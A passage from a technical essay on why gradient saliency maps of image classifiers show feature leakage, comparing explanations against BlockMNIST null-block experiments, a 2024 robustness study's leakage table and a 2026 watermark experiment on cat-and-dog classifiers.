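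They conjecture that the second classifier is the max-margin solution for attacks close to 0.5, but have no proof. The exact formula can't be right for this example, because an attack of 0.5 changes its output to −1.5. Units with a higher threshold, such as max(0, 2x_i − 1), would stay correct for any attack below 0.5, so the general idea could still hold.

The theorem has limits as an explanation of real networks. It shows that a max-margin classifier with leakage exists, but not that training always finds it. The classifier in the example is also linear for s between −1 and 1, so it gives every image essentially the same map.

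### What each explanation predicts for the null block

An accurate density model would not highlight the null block, even though the block has sharp edges and a definite structure. The score points from an image towards its denoised version, and a perfect denoiser would return the clean block unchanged, so the score there is zero. The density does depend on the block, because altering one of its pixels would produce a large score pointing back to the original, but a gradient map of the unaltered image wouldn't show this.

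| Explanation | Null block when the digit's position varies | Null block when the digit is always at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit density model, if accurate | Dark | Dark |
| Shape of the evidence in the image shown | Dark | Dark |
| Architecture | Outlines of the square | Outlines of the square |
| Data written into the weights | Traces of digits | No traces of digits, perhaps a faint square |
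| Lost sensitivity off the data manifold | Dark in robust networks, no clear prediction for ordinary ones | The same |
| Result for ordinary networks | Bright, with digit-like shapes | Dark |

Only the explanation based on data in the weights predicts both results for ordinary networks. Under this explanation, the first layer's weights contain sums of training images, which include digits in both positions only if the training images do. The fixed-position result is also evidence against architecture as the main source, because both experiments use the same networks and square.

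A very crude density model could also fit these results. With enough noise, a denoiser can no longer tell which block contains the digit, so it fills the null block with a mixture of the square and an average digit. Its score would contain traces of a digit there only when the digit's position varies. By a rough count of the pixels, this would take noise several times larger than the whole brightness range, so such a model would be far from the true density.

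A null block that differed from image to image would separate the explanations better. An accurate density model would respond to the block, even though the evidence would still be only in the digit. The images in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) would suit this test. In each one, a large digit determines the label, and smaller digits and noise surround it.

For photographs, leakage means that a map's structure can come from where evidence occurs across the dataset, regardless of what the image shows. Because subjects are often near the centre, leakage alone could brighten the middle of a map and help it pass a crude localisation test. But leakage can't explain why a map highlights a bird in the corner of the frame. For that, the set of active units has to depend on the image in a way that it doesn't in the theorem's classifier.

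### Later tests with uninformative patterns

In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) repeated the BlockMNIST experiment with integrated gradients and again found leakage, which they measured by the total length of the attributions in the null block. The last row of the table shows their method, which penalises the gradient of log Σ_j exp f_j(x), the part shared by all the logits.

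| Training | Leakage | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack, limited per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 3.324 | 99.02% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, repeated steps | 2.313 | 98.97% | 28.05% |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 3.461 | 94.56% | 21.14% |
| Penalty on the shared part | 2.259 | 93.05% | 29.36% |

Gradient-norm regularisation made the network much more robust but hardly reduced the leakage, so Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness isn't sufficient to prevent it. The low leakage with their own penalty is harder to interpret. On a confidently classified image, the shared part is nearly the same as the gradient of the predicted logit, so the two penalties should have similar effects there. Their measure of leakage also depends on the overall scale of the logits, and it can't detect a digit-like shape in the black areas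 around the square because integrated gradients multiply by the image.

An experiment with photographs seems to contradict the fixed-position result. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using three different training sets. A translucent watermark appeared in a fixed place on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first set had an AUROC, a measure of how well they separate the classes, that fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark was uninformative, so they were clearly using it.

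Yet maps from five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Whether the test image contained the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in that area's importance, while the watermark's relation to the class during training explained at most 3%. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge filter.

This result probably reflects the attribution methods more than the gradients. Clark and colleagues did not test the plain gradient. Their methods included DeconvNet and integrated gradients, which can both reproduce parts of the image for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. The watermark also received much less importance when smaller numbers represented brighter pixels, as one would expect from methods that multiply by the image. Computing the plain gradient for the same three groups of networks would show whether it also highlights a watermark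 that the network had no reason to use.
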